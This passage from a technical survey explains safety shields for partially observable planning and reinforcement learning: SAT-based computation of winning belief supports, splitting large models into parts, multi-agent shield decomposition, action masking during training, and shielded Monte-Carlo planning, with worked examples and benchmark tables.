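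The variables C ensure safety by marking every state the policy can reach, none of which may be bad. The variables P ensure progress by requiring a path to the goal from every marked state. The formula checks for this path from each hidden state separately, so it gives the right answer in the example with the guard. To account for partial observability, A depends on the observation, so states that look the same get the same actions. If the policy has several actions for one observation, it picks among them at random, and their probabilities don't affect the result.

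Junges and colleagues illustrate the search with a small maze, adapted from a standard test problem:

```
1   2   3   4   5
6       7       8
9      10      11
```

The agent can move between neighbouring cells and sees only which directions are open. Cell 10 is the goal, and cells 9 and 11 are bad. Cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same because each is open to the north and south. Cells 2 and 4 also look the same as each other.

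The solver finds a memoryless policy that wins from cells 1 and 5. The agent goes east from cell 1 and west from cell 5. In cells 2 and 4 it can't tell which way the middle is, so it goes east or west at random. It may return to the corner a few times, but it reaches cell 3 with probability one and then goes south twice. The longest of the shortest paths, from cells 1 and 5, has four steps, so k = 4 is enough.

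No such policy exists from the support {6, 8}. Going south from cell 6 or cell 8 leads to a bad cell, so the policy may only go north when it sees this kind of cell. But cell 7 looks the same, and the agent can only enter the goal by going south from there. The formula therefore has no solution, although a person could easily reach the goal by going north, seeing which corner it is, walking to the middle and going south. That plan requires the agent to remember that it has already left the side passage.

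One way to give a policy memory is to build the memory into the model. If the memory can take m values, the model becomes m times as large, and a memoryless policy in the larger model corresponds to a policy with memory in the original. The user has to guess m as well as k, and the formula grows with both.

Small values often suffice. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies compared their method with a program that builds the graph of supports explicitly, with a limit of 30 minutes for each model. In one family of models, a robot crosses a grid with walls and traps. The explicit program took 129 seconds for 3,573 states and ran out of time at 4,189. The SAT solver took 0.6 seconds for 3,573 states and about 19 minutes for 39,273. All of these grids needed exactly two memory contents, as the solver proved that one was not enough. The advantage was smaller on a family of rover problems, where the largest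 model took the SAT solver 79 seconds and the explicit program 197.

### Building a region with shortcuts

This search produces one policy for one starting support, but a shield needs a whole region of supports, and a larger region gives the agent more freedom. Junges and colleagues therefore run the search repeatedly, using the results of earlier runs in each new one.

When the solver finds a winning policy, the algorithm records the supports from which that policy wins and adds an action to the model, called a shortcut, which stands for "follow that policy from here on". From any state where the recorded policy wins, the shortcut leads directly to the goal. From any other state, it leads to a bad state, so that the solver will not use it there. Shortcuts change which supports a memoryless policy can win from, but the full set of winning supports stays the same because the agent could have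 followed the recorded policy anyway.

In the maze, the first policy wins from cells 1 and 5, among others. With the shortcut, the agent can win from {6, 8} by going north from a side passage and taking the shortcut in the corner. It will then go south in cell 7, even though it went north in cells 6 and 8, because it has switched policies by then. The starting support can also include cell 7, because going north from there leads to cell 3, where the shortcut also works. So {6, 7, 8} is winning too.

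The algorithm no longer needs a starting support. Instead, it requires the next policy to win from at least one support that does not fit inside a recorded one, and it stops when the solver proves that no such policy exists. It also no longer needs the path length k, because it gives each state a numerical rank. Every state the policy can reach must have an allowed action that may lead to a state of lower rank. Because there are finitely many states, a path of falling ranks must end at a goal. In the maze, cell 10 could have rank 0, cell 7 rank 1, cell 3 rank 2, cells 2 and 4 rank 3, and cells 1 and 5 rank 4. Plain SAT solvers do not handle numbers, so Junges and colleagues use z3, a solver for formulas that mix logic with arithmetic.

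Adding an action to the model after every success would mean writing a new formula each time. The final version instead expresses the shortcuts through extra variables:

- D(s) is true if the agent follows a recorded policy from state s.
- I(z) is the number of the recorded support whose policy the agent follows after observation z.
- F(z) is true if the agent first takes one ordinary action after z and follows a recorded policy from the next state.

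If D(s) is true, the support selected by I(z) must contain s. States that look the same share one value of I(z), so the agent cannot choose a different recorded policy for each hidden state. F(z) covers plans such as "step forward once, then do what you would do here", which would otherwise need an extra bit of memory whenever the next state looks the same as the current one.

Two further measures save time. After each success, the solver keeps the choices it made and tries to extend them to more states. Between runs, a quick graph search looks for observations that don't need the solver because a single action leads from every state with that observation into the known region.

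### What the search can miss

Every support that the algorithm records comes with a policy that wins from it. Junges and colleagues prove that the recorded region is productive after every round, so one can stop the algorithm at any time and use the region found so far. The region may still miss some winning supports, because the search considers only policies that are memoryless until they take a shortcut.

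A lock with two buttons shows how this happens. The agent must alternate between the buttons, starting with left. Each correct press opens the lock with probability one half, and a wrong press sets off an alarm, which is the bad state. The lock looks the same each time a correct press fails to open it, but the agent can keep count. Its support is therefore always a single state, either {left next} or {right next}, and it opens the lock with probability one by alternating.

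The algorithm finds neither support. A memoryless policy has only one set of actions for the lock, and any such set eventually allows a wrong press. The agent could press left and then take a shortcut from {right next}, but only if that support were already in the region, and adding it would require a shortcut from {left next}. Elimination handles the lock because it starts with both supports in the region and removes neither. Adding one bit of memory to the model also solves the problem, but doubles the model's size. With enough memory the algorithm finds every winning support, but the formulas then grow as fast as the graph of supports that the algorithm was meant to avoid.

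A missing support makes the shield stricter but never less safe. If the agent's starting support is missing, however, the shield allows no actions, even though a winning policy exists.

### How the methods performed in 2021

In 2021, Junges and colleagues published experiments on six grid tasks, each in two sizes, for a total of twelve models. They ran the experiments on one core of a MacBook Pro, with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. In Rocks, the agent must bring back a valuable rock without picking up a dangerous one, and can only tell them apart by inspecting them from the next cell. Refuel is the rover task with charging stations, with noisy readings of position and battery level. In Evade, a robot with limited sight must get past a faster pursuer. In Avoid, it must keep away from patrols, and in Intercept, it must meet another agent before that agent leaves the grid.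 Obstacle has hidden traps, uncertain movement and almost no sensing.

The table gives times in seconds for the larger version of each task. "Whole region" is the time until the iterative method found no more supports, and "start only" is the time until it found a policy for the initial support. The one-shot column is for the method of Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, which also looks only for a policy from the initial support.

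| Model | States | Supports | Winning supports found | Whole region | Start only | One-shot, tuned | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 | 226 | no result | out of time |
| Refuel | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 3 | 2 | under 1 | out of memory |
| Evade | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 613 | 576 | 270 | out of time |
| Avoid | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 | 40 | 53 | out of time |
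| Intercept | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁴ | 86 | 2 | 1 | out of time |
| Obstacle | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 | under 1 | 195 | out of memory |

The iterative method finished on all twelve models. The number of states predicts its running time poorly. The Rocks model took more than eight times as long as the Intercept model, although Intercept has almost six times as many states. Rocks needed 284 rounds and 13,650 calls to the solver, the most of any model.

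For finding a policy from the initial support, the iterative method was faster than the one-shot method on six models, slower on five, and tied on one. But Junges and colleagues had searched by hand for the one-shot method's best memory size and path length on each model, and did not count the time this took. With two memory contents and a path length of 30 for every model, the one-shot method solved four of the twelve.

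The method based on decision diagrams finished on only three models, all smaller versions, and took 400, 219 and 6 seconds, compared with 19, 6 and 2 for the iterative method. Junges and colleagues report that the iterative method missed no winning supports on their benchmarks. The published results allow that comparison only on these three models, so it provides little evidence about the larger ones.

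Stopping the computation early saves time but restricts the agent more. On the larger Avoid model, the method had found a policy for the initial support after 40 seconds, with about 7 × 10¹⁰ winning supports. The full run took 745 seconds and found about four million times as many. When Junges and colleagues let a shielded agent move at random through the grids, it moved more freely with the larger regions. It never entered a bad state and always reached the goal eventually, though often after many steps. The theorem already guarantees both outcomes for a correct model, so these runs mainly test the software rather than the method.

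### Newer methods

The iterative method is still in use; *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* computes its regions with it. The most direct speed-up from 2025 appears to come from Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, who split a model into parts and compute a shield for each part in parallel. Most other recent work addresses related questions.

*Revealing POMDPs* (2025) deals with models in which the observations reveal the exact state from time to time. This removes the difficulty with the guard, because once the agent knows the state, a path from its belief support is a path from the true state. The result does not help with the many real systems in which the agent never learns the exact state.

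*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) relaxes the requirement from success with probability one to success with a probability as close to one as the user likes. With a small memory, finding such policies is as hard as in the probability-one case, so a SAT solver could in principle do it, but the paper leaves an efficient formula to future work.

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, start from a sampling-based planner that has no guarantee. They learn a small controller from the planner's choices, then check it against the model. Their prototype solved problems that limit the probability of harm and are difficult for existing tools. But the method produces a single verified controller, and a shield built from it would leave the agent no choice of action, so the controller is closer to a fallback policy.

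Zhou and colleagues still use winning supports when success cannot be guaranteed. If a belief gives probability p to the states of some winning support, an agent that follows that support's policy succeeds with probability at least p. In the two-door example without listening, consider an agent that is 99% sure the danger is on the left. Its support {L, R} is not winning, so a reach-avoid shield allows no action. But {L} is winning, and by opening the right door the agent escapes with probability at least 99%. Their planner uses this bound as its reward and searches for actions that raise it. Unlike the winning region, the bound depends on the belief's actual probabilities.

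## Splitting models that are too large

Each state added to a model doubles the number of possible supports. A model with 40 states has about a trillion, while four separate models with 10 states each have about 4,000 in total. Splitting a model can therefore save a lot of work, but the parts can't be analyzed entirely independently. An action that looks safe in one part may take the agent into an unsafe situation in another, and an agent that can't tell which part it is in needs an action that is safe in every part it might be in.

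### One room at a time

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, by Shili Sheng, David Parker and Lu Feng, splits a grid into rooms. Its main example is a 6 × 6 grid with four rooms of nine cells, connected by doors. A robot starts in the top-left corner and must reach a flag in the bottom-right corner without hitting an obstacle. Each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2, and its position sensors are noisy.

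Each room has its own model, which contains the room's cells and its outlets. An outlet is a cell outside the room that the robot can reach from inside the room in one move. The top-left room has four outlets, two beyond each door. In the room's model, outlets are absorbing, so a robot that reaches one never leaves it.

Only one room contains the flag, so the other three models start without a goal. The algorithm supplies their goals as follows:

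1. Compute the winning region of the room with the flag, using the SAT method of Junges and colleagues.
2. For each neighbouring room, find the outlets that are winning in the flag room. Make them the neighbour's goals and compute its winning region.
3. Whenever a room gains a goal, check its neighbours again. Stop when no room gains any more.

The region for the whole grid is the union of the rooms' regions. At run time, the planner allows an action only if every support the action may lead to is in this union. A support that spans two rooms can be in the union only if one room's model covers all of it, as when the support consists of a cell and a nearby outlet.

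Sheng and colleagues prove that the union is productive by following a path from room to room. The proof requires that when the robot leaves one room, its whole support is winning in the next. It isn't enough for each outlet to be winning separately. Suppose a hall leads into the room with the two doors, the robot cannot listen, and it doesn't know where the danger is. {L} and {R} are each winning, so an algorithm that passes back single states would make L and R goals for the hall. The robot would enter, and the shield would then block both doors. An implementation should therefore pass back winning supports rather than single winning states.

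### A safe cell lost at the border

Splitting can also lose supports that are winning in the full model. Sheng and colleagues give a second grid in which this happens at g14, the cell in row 1, column 4, just inside the top-right room. Going east from g14 hits an obstacle two cells away with probability 0.2, and going south hits an obstacle in the adjacent cell with probability 0.8.

The robot can still get out by going west, back into the top-left room, and then east again. If it slides two cells from g13, it skips g14 and lands on g15, where a safe route to the flag begins. If it stops at g14, it goes back and tries again. It reaches g15 with probability one, so g14 is winning.

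The room-by-room algorithm cannot find this. The top-left room's only goal is g15, and g14 is one of its absorbing outlets, so a robot that stops at g14 has failed. The algorithm counts g13 as winning only once g14 is, and g14 only once g12 and g13 are. The SAT search failed in the same way on the lock with two buttons. Missing this solution makes the shield stricter but no less safe, and a designer could avoid the problem by putting these four cells in the same part.

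With a one-hour limit, the whole-model method failed on three of the nine test models, which had 1,081, about 37,000 and 1.2 million states. The room-by-room method produced a shield for all nine.

### A shield for each part

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu also give each part absorbing border states, but no part depends on another's results, so a computer can work on all of them at once. Every state of the full model must be a non-border state of at least one part. A bad state is bad in every part that contains it, even as a border state.

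The combination happens at run time. If Sᵢ is the set of states that belong to part i, and B is the agent's support, then

shield(B) = ⋂ᵢ shieldᵢ(B ∩ Sᵢ).

For example, if the agent could be in the top-left or the top-right quadrant of a grid, each quadrant's shield looks up the possible states in that quadrant, and the agent may take only the actions that both shields allow. If a part contains no state of B, its shield must allow every action. Tracking one support for the full model and dividing it among the parts is safest, because a tracker that uses only one part's transitions cannot detect when the agent arrives from another part.

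In their experiments, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu split larger versions of four of the grid tasks from 2021 by hand. Obstacle and Refuel have one part for each quadrant. Evade and Intercept have 16, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. They suggest that an automatic method could look for groups of states with few transitions between them, but leave this to future work.

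The table gives their results, with times in seconds. "None" means no result after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Model | States, whole | States per part | Time, whole | Time, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 37 | 18 | 5 |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 50 | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 101 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | 145 | none | 1,605 |
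| Refuel(6,8) | 270 | 101 | 6 | 6 |
| Refuel(8,10) | 641 | 270 | 109 | 24 |
| Refuel(10,12) | 1,201 | 651 | 816 | 150 |
| Refuel(16,18) | 4,609 | 1,235 | none | 860 |
| Evade(6,2) | 4,232 | 1,833 | 142 | 120 |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 2,501 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Evade(10,2) | 16,391 | 7,121 | none | 1,609 |
| Evade(16,2) | not given | 14,501 | none | 9,601 |
| Intercept(7,1) | 4,705 | 2,501 | 116 | 32 |
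| Intercept(10,1) | 9,690 | 4,705 | 1,861 | 450 |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | 10,032 | none | 4,601 |

Splitting saved no time on Obstacle(6) or Refuel(6,8). Among the cases where both methods finished, it helped most on Obstacle(10), where it was about eleven times as fast. The model of each part also includes the border cells and the cells from which the agent may enter, so a quadrant of Obstacle(8) has 37 of the 65 states even though it covers only a quarter of the grid.

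The paper claims that splitting makes it possible to shield environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than before, but its table does not support this. The largest model solved whole has 10,368 states, and the largest model of known size solved in parts has 49,235, less than five times as many. The table omits the full size of Evade(16,2). Even if Evade models grew with the fourth power of the grid's width, faster than the listed ones do, it would have about 107,000 states, ten times as many as the largest model solved whole. The number of possible supports does grow by far more than a factor of 100, but the table measures size in states.

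The comparison also leaves out earlier work. In 2021, Junges and colleagues solved a 13,021-state model without splitting it, and in 2023 the room-by-room method handled a model with 1.2 million states. The tasks differed, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

### Two doors in two parts

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that a combined avoid shield never lets the agent enter a bad state. For example, suppose one part contains L, another contains R, and both contain *harm* and *goal*. The agent starts with the support {L, R}. The first part's shield looks up {L} and allows listening and the right door. The second looks up {R} and allows listening and the left door. Listening is the only action both shields allow, and it is also the only action allowed by the shield for the whole model.

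Without the listening action, the first shield allows only the right door and the second allows only the left, so their intersection is empty. Every condition of the theorem still holds. No allowed run is unsafe, but only because the agent cannot take any action.

As shown in the last section, {L, R} is not winning without listening, so a shield for the whole model would not help the agent either. But computing that shield would reveal the conflict to the designer, whereas the split computation succeeds in both parts and the conflict appears only when someone combines them.

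If the hall in front of the doors is made a third part, splitting causes a deadlock that the agent could have avoided. In the hall, the agent can wait or enter the room, and once it enters it cannot go back. A shield for the whole model allows only waiting. The split shield also allows entering, because L and R are harmless border states in the hall's model, and an agent that enters gets stuck in front of the doors.

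The paper's absorbing border states make everything beyond the border look harmless unless the border state is itself bad, although the paper calls them a "conservative overapproximation". This can cause a deadlock even when the agent knows exactly where it is. If every action in a border cell leads to a bad state, the shield on the near side lets the agent enter the cell, and the shield on the far side then blocks every action.

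### Ruling out the deadlock

The simplest remedy is an action that is safe everywhere. If waiting never changes the state, as may be true of a parked rover, every part's avoid shield can allow it, so the intersection of their allowed actions is never empty. An aeroplane in flight has no such action.

Another remedy is to keep states that look the same in the same part. If each state has one observation, all states in a support look the same, so each support falls within a single part and no two shields can conflict. Results still have to be passed between parts, because a border support counts as bad if the next part has no safe action there. This remedy does not suit models such as Obstacle, where the agent observes only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. Nearly all cells look alike, so any useful split puts some of them in different parts.

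For other models, before using the combined shield, the designer has to check it by applying the elimination method from the last section to the supports that can occur at the borders. If many supports cross borders, this check may take as much computation as solving the whole model.

The paper's procedure for reach-avoid shields does not rule out the deadlock. If a part has no goal, the procedure uses some of its border states as substitute goals. These are the states that lead to a part that contains the real goal or is connected to it through other parts. This checks that the parts are connected, but not that the agent can win from the state in which it enters a part. In the two-door example without listening, {L} and {R} each have a door that leads to *goal*, so both local shields exist, but their intersection is empty. With the hall added, L and R become the hall's goals, and entering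 the room counts as a success for its shield. The algorithm then intersects the allowed actions without checking that any remain.

Even if the sets of actions the two shields allow overlapped, this would guarantee only the avoid condition. For example, if the agent at the doors can wait but not listen, waiting is the only action both shields allow, so the agent never gets out. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu state a theorem for avoid shields only.

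### Several agents with different views

Models also become too large when they contain several agents, since the computation needed for a shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, divide the state space into areas with one shield each. An agent joins or leaves a shield as it crosses a border, and the shield replaces unsafe actions with a default such as staying put. The agents in an area must be able to communicate with its shield. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead give each agent its own shield. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one agent's shield can be computed on the assumption that the other agents keep their own guarantees. For instance, a car in a queue can be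 guaranteed not to hit the car ahead if that car is guaranteed not to reverse.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, deal with agents that see different things and cannot communicate. They first compute a central shield, as if one controller saw the full state and commanded every agent. For each state s, this gives a set Safe(s) of joint actions, each of which assigns one action to every agent. They then look for individual shields D₁, …, Dₖ, one for each of the k agents, such that

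D₁(o₁) × … × Dₖ(oₖ) is non-empty and contained in Safe(s)

for every state s that can occur and all observations o₁, …, oₖ that the agents may receive there. Each agent can then choose freely from its own set, and every combination of choices is safe. Melcer and colleagues prove that a team with such shields never deadlocks.

Finding these sets takes some care, because fixing one robot's action can leave another with no safe action. Suppose two robots must turn the same way in one state and opposite ways in another, and only the first robot can tell the two states apart. If the designer decides that the first robot always turns left, the second must turn left in one state and right in the other. It cannot tell which state it is in, and no action is allowed in both. If the second robot always turns left instead, the first can turn left in one state and right in the other, so both states are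 safe.

A simple method picks one such arrangement arbitrarily for each state and fails if any agent ends up with an empty set of actions. Melcer and colleagues instead use a SAT solver to choose the arrangements, requiring that every agent keep at least one action after every observation. The algorithm of Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu lacks this check. No algorithm can decide in every case whether suitable individual shields exist. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm always stops, so it sometimes reports failure when a solution exists, for example because its shields use only the latest observation or a fixed number of recent ones.

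In one test, two agents on a 6 × 6 grid see only adjacent squares and must keep moving. Each has a flashlight that reveals the other agent up to five squares away for one step and then has to recharge. The simple method failed on this task. The SAT method took less than 0.1 seconds when the shields used only the latest observation, 3 seconds when they also used one earlier observation, and 273 seconds with two. These times exclude computing the central shield, which often takes much longer. The central shield works on states rather than supports, which avoids one source of exponential growth, but its model must still contain all the agents.

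The extra observations made the shields far less restrictive. When a flashlight took five steps to recharge, trained agents averaged a score of −20.6 with shields that used only the latest observation, 56.0 with shields that also used one earlier observation, and 67.1 with shields that also used two. They scored 81.6 with the central shield, which had access to the full state. Agents without a shield scored 83.5 but committed about five safety violations per 100 episodes.

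In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each agent's shield a longer memory. The designer specifies which sequences of states are acceptable, and each local shield tracks the situations that fit its agent's observations so far. This can work even for agents that see nothing, if they follow a fixed plan and count their steps.

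Yang and Yoshida also measured how often a shield left agents with no safe action. They put three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and let them move at random among the allowed actions. Without a shield, the collision rate was 97%. Their most permissive shield prevented every collision, but it ran out of safe actions in 41% of runs when the agents could see one cell away, and in 2% when they could see two. A stricter shield never ran out, but all three agents reached their targets in less than 1% of runs, compared with 26% and 53% for the permissive one. Yang and Yoshida's software passes the shielded model to a model checker, which computes the highest and lowest probability of running out of safe actions across all policies the agents could follow, so a designer can learn of such failures before the agents start.

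## Using a shield in learning and planning

A learning algorithm can use a finished shield at every step of training, and a planning algorithm can use one while searching possible futures. In both cases, the shield's guarantee holds only if the tracked support contains every state the system could be in.

### Learning with a mask

At each step of shielded training, a tracker updates the support, the shield looks up the allowed actions, and the learned policy picks one of them. Many policies are neural networks that give each action a score ℓ(a) and turn the scores into probabilities. With a mask, the probability of an allowed action is

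π(a) = exp(ℓ(a)) / Σ exp(ℓ(a′)),

where the sum runs over the actions a′ in shield(B). All other actions have probability zero.

After the agent in front of the two doors has heard "left", its still untrained network might give listening a score of 1, the left door 2 and the right door 0.5. Without a mask, the agent would open the dangerous left door 63% of the time. With the mask, it would listen 62% of the time and open the right door 38% of the time.

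Other algorithms, such as deep Q-learning (DQN), estimate the future reward of each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. The mask must apply both to these choices and to the actions the agent explores at random. It must also apply when the algorithm estimates the value of the next situation. Otherwise, the agent will value situations for rewards it could get only by taking a forbidden action.

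Carr and colleagues used the masking function in TF-Agents, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms. They also gave some agents the belief support as an extra input, which helps because the support summarizes the history. In one of their sketches, the agent sees either orange or blue early on and must choose between two actions at the end according to the colour. An agent that receives only the latest observation must learn to remember the colour. The support already contains this information, because it lists only states that fit the colour.

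The shield speeds up learning by keeping the agent out of regions where it has nothing useful to learn. Another example has a dead-end region with no goal and no danger, a safe region that always leads to the goal, and a risky region where a small chance of harm remains. An agent that moves at random enters the safe region in only a third of its episodes (attempts at the task). If the risky region has the shorter path to the goal, the agent may learn to prefer it before encountering the danger. A reach-avoid shield blocks the dead-end and risky regions, so the agent spends every episode in the safe one.

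### Six grids and five learning methods

Carr and colleagues tested these ideas on smaller versions of the grid tasks from 2021: Rocks, Refuel, Evade, Avoid, Intercept and Obstacle. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute. They trained agents with five deep learning methods. One was REINFORCE, which waits until an episode ends and then makes the actions of well-rewarded episodes more likely. They trained the REINFORCE agents for 5,000 episodes and tested them every 100 episodes. They trained the agents using the other four methods (DQN, its variant DDQN, PPO and SAC) for 100,000 steps. Most episodes lasted no more than 100 steps.

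The following table gives the number of safety violations by REINFORCE agents, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, agents caused harm in 63% of their training episodes. If the count after learning also covers 5,000 episodes, as the paper's caption suggests, the trained agents still caused harm in about 20% of them. The shielded agents' counts of zero follow from the theorem on graph-preserving models, because the shield's model had the same transitions as the simulator.

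On Obstacle, the grid with hidden traps, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. An untrained agent with a shield therefore regularly receives the reward for success, so the learning algorithm has successful episodes to learn from. REINFORCE then needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn the task from the observations alone, and far fewer with the belief support as input.

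The support is much less useful without the shield. On the same task, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed. This agent did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. It had the information it needed to stay safe, but it first had to learn what the list meant and could ignore it at any time.

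One unshielded DQN agent shows why a learner may take a risk even when it knows its support. Its position on the Obstacle grid was uncertain, and it valued moving west at 733, south at 784, north at 606 and east at 687. It went south twice and hit a trap, which carried a penalty of 1,000. Going south was highly advantageous from some of the cells it might have been in and dangerous from others. When the support contained only the dangerous cells, the agent valued south at −456. Unlike the shield, an agent that maximizes expected reward averages over the possible states, so a good result in the likely states can outweigh a disaster in an unlikely one.

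The unshielded agents may have scored poorly partly because Carr and colleagues mostly used the library's default settings and did not tune them for each task. A carefully tuned agent might have learned faster. They also showed that partial observability caused much of the difficulty. When they let the agents see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy on all six tasks, even without a shield. Adding small rewards for getting closer to the goal sped up early learning but sometimes lowered the final score, and it seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks.

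### Where the shield helped little

A shield can keep the goal reachable but still hard to find. On Evade, where the agent has to get past a faster robot, a random policy reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% of the time with one. A learner with a shield still needs many episodes to get its first reward.

In Carr and colleagues' experiments, adding the shield also improved training only slightly on Evade. The shield seldom blocked anything there, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good move or could scan the grid to shrink its support. Many of the blocked actions had only a tiny chance of causing a collision, so an unshielded agent that took them earned almost the same average reward. Average reward is therefore a poor measure of safety in a task where the harm is rare.

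On Refuel, the shield made performance worse in short episodes. The rover needs lucky moves to cross the grid on one charge. The shield makes it turn back and recharge before it can get stranded, so it may need several attempts, and it earns nothing if the episode ends before one succeeds. Without the shield, the rover took the risk and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, though it sometimes ran out of power. The difference faded as episodes got longer. A reach-avoid guarantee sets no deadline for reaching the goal, so a designer who trains with short episodes may wrongly conclude that the shield keeps the agent from doing its job.

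### Taking the shield away

In the removal experiments, Carr and colleagues kept the shield on for the first 1,000 episodes. For gradual removal, they then applied it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.

Removing the shield suddenly works badly because a masked agent has never tried the forbidden actions or been penalized for them, so the network's scores for them are more or less arbitrary. Gradual removal lets the agent occasionally try one and learn from the result, but the agents needed an average of 27 violations to learn what the shield had been preventing. That is acceptable in a simulator, but each violation could be an accident on a real road.

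The figure of 27 also understates how dangerous the agents were at that stage, because the shield was still on part of the time. The five violations after learning are a better measure of the final policy. If they also come from 5,000 episodes, the rate is one in 1,000. That rate is acceptable for a vacuum cleaner bumping into a chair, but a delivery drone that flies 1,000 times a day would crash about once a day.

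Carr and colleagues give two reasons for removing a shield. It may be too strict, because entering some of the bad states is unfortunate but not dangerous. And a policy without a shield is easier to analyse with tools that verify neural networks. The first is a good reason if the harm is tolerable, although the designer could also take those states out of AVOID and compute a new shield. The second justifies removing the shield for the analysis, but it justifies leaving the shield off afterwards only if the analysis proves the network safe.

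Saving computation is a weak reason to remove the shield. The agents in the removal experiment used the belief support as an input, so they need the tracker even without a shield, and the shield adds only a lookup. The shield should stay on where a violation would be serious and nobody has verified the network.

### Planning by sampling

A planner uses a model of the environment to choose each action while the agent is operating, so it does not need a trained policy. Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, is a widely used method for large POMDPs. It represents the belief with sampled states called particles. If 9,900 of 10,000 particles are states with clean air and 100 are states with gas, the belief gives clean air a probability of about 99%.

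POMCP builds a tree whose nodes are possible histories. In the version that Zhou and colleagues describe, each node records how often the search has visited it, the average return from there, and a set of particles. The search repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. Pick a random particle from the root, which stands for the present history, and treat it as the true state.
2. Move down the tree, choosing an action at each node and using a simulator to draw the next state, observation and reward.
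3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it, and continue with simple or random actions up to a fixed depth.
4. Use the total reward to update the averages at every node on the path.

In step 2, the search takes the action a with the highest value of

V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha)),

where h is the history at the node, ha is that history followed by a, V is the average return so far, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The square root is large for actions that the search has seldom tried, so it keeps returning to them. When the search ends, the agent takes the action with the best average at the root, receives a real observation, and starts again from the matching node.

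### Checking the first action or every action

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* adds a shield to POMCP in two ways. One is pruning at the root, which tests each available action before the search begins. The program simulates the action once from every particle, groups the resulting states by observation, and deletes the action if any group lies outside the winning region. On the paper's main grid, for example, a robot that may be in column 2 or 3 of the top row must not go east, because it could slide from column 3 into an obstacle in column 5.

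Pruning at the root keeps the next action safe, but the simulated steps after it may still pass through unsafe states. Suppose a short route to the flag leads through an obstacle. The simulated robot drives through it for a small penalty and collects the large reward, so the search sends the real robot towards the obstacle. The shield then stops the real robot from entering the obstacle, so the trip is wasted.

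The alternative is to check every simulated action. Each time the simulator draws a new state, the program adds it to the particles at the new node and tests whether the set is still winning. If not, the program deletes the action that led there. The averages then come from futures that the shield would allow.

Sheng and colleagues ran 40,000 simulations for each planning step, started with 10,000 particles, and averaged ten runs of each method on each model. The table shows their results with the room-by-room shield, the only one they could compute for all nine models. Times are in seconds per planning step. "Unsafe" is the average number of visits to unsafe states in a run without a shield; it was zero with either form of shielding.

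| Model | Unsafe, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, root | Return, every action | Time, no shield | Time, root | Time, every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(6) | 1.0 | 978.9 | 921.7 | 968.7 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Obstacle(8) | 2.0 | 972.0 | 962.9 | 979.8 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Obstacle(9) | 1.9 | 974.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Refuel(6,8) | 20.4 | 861.4 | 912.8 | 917.8 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
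| Refuel(9,6) | 40.0 | 741.9 | −259.6 | 760.8 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 0.81 |
| Refuel(12,8) | 192.1 | −199.0 | −248.4 | 933.6 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| Rocks(6,3) | 0.7 | 1,001.1 | 840.6 | 1,062.3 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Rocks(8,4) | 0.5 | 1,013.3 | 406.6 | 1,091.5 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Rocks(9,6) | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | −119.0 | 540.4 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.40 |

Checking every action gave a higher return than pruning at the root on all nine models. The difference was largest on Refuel(12,8), where the robot receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching its target. It nearly always reached the target when every action was checked, but rarely, if ever, with pruning at the root. Compared with no shield at all, checking every action raised the return on six models and lowered it on three, though the only large drop was on Rocks(9,6), where the return fell by almost half.

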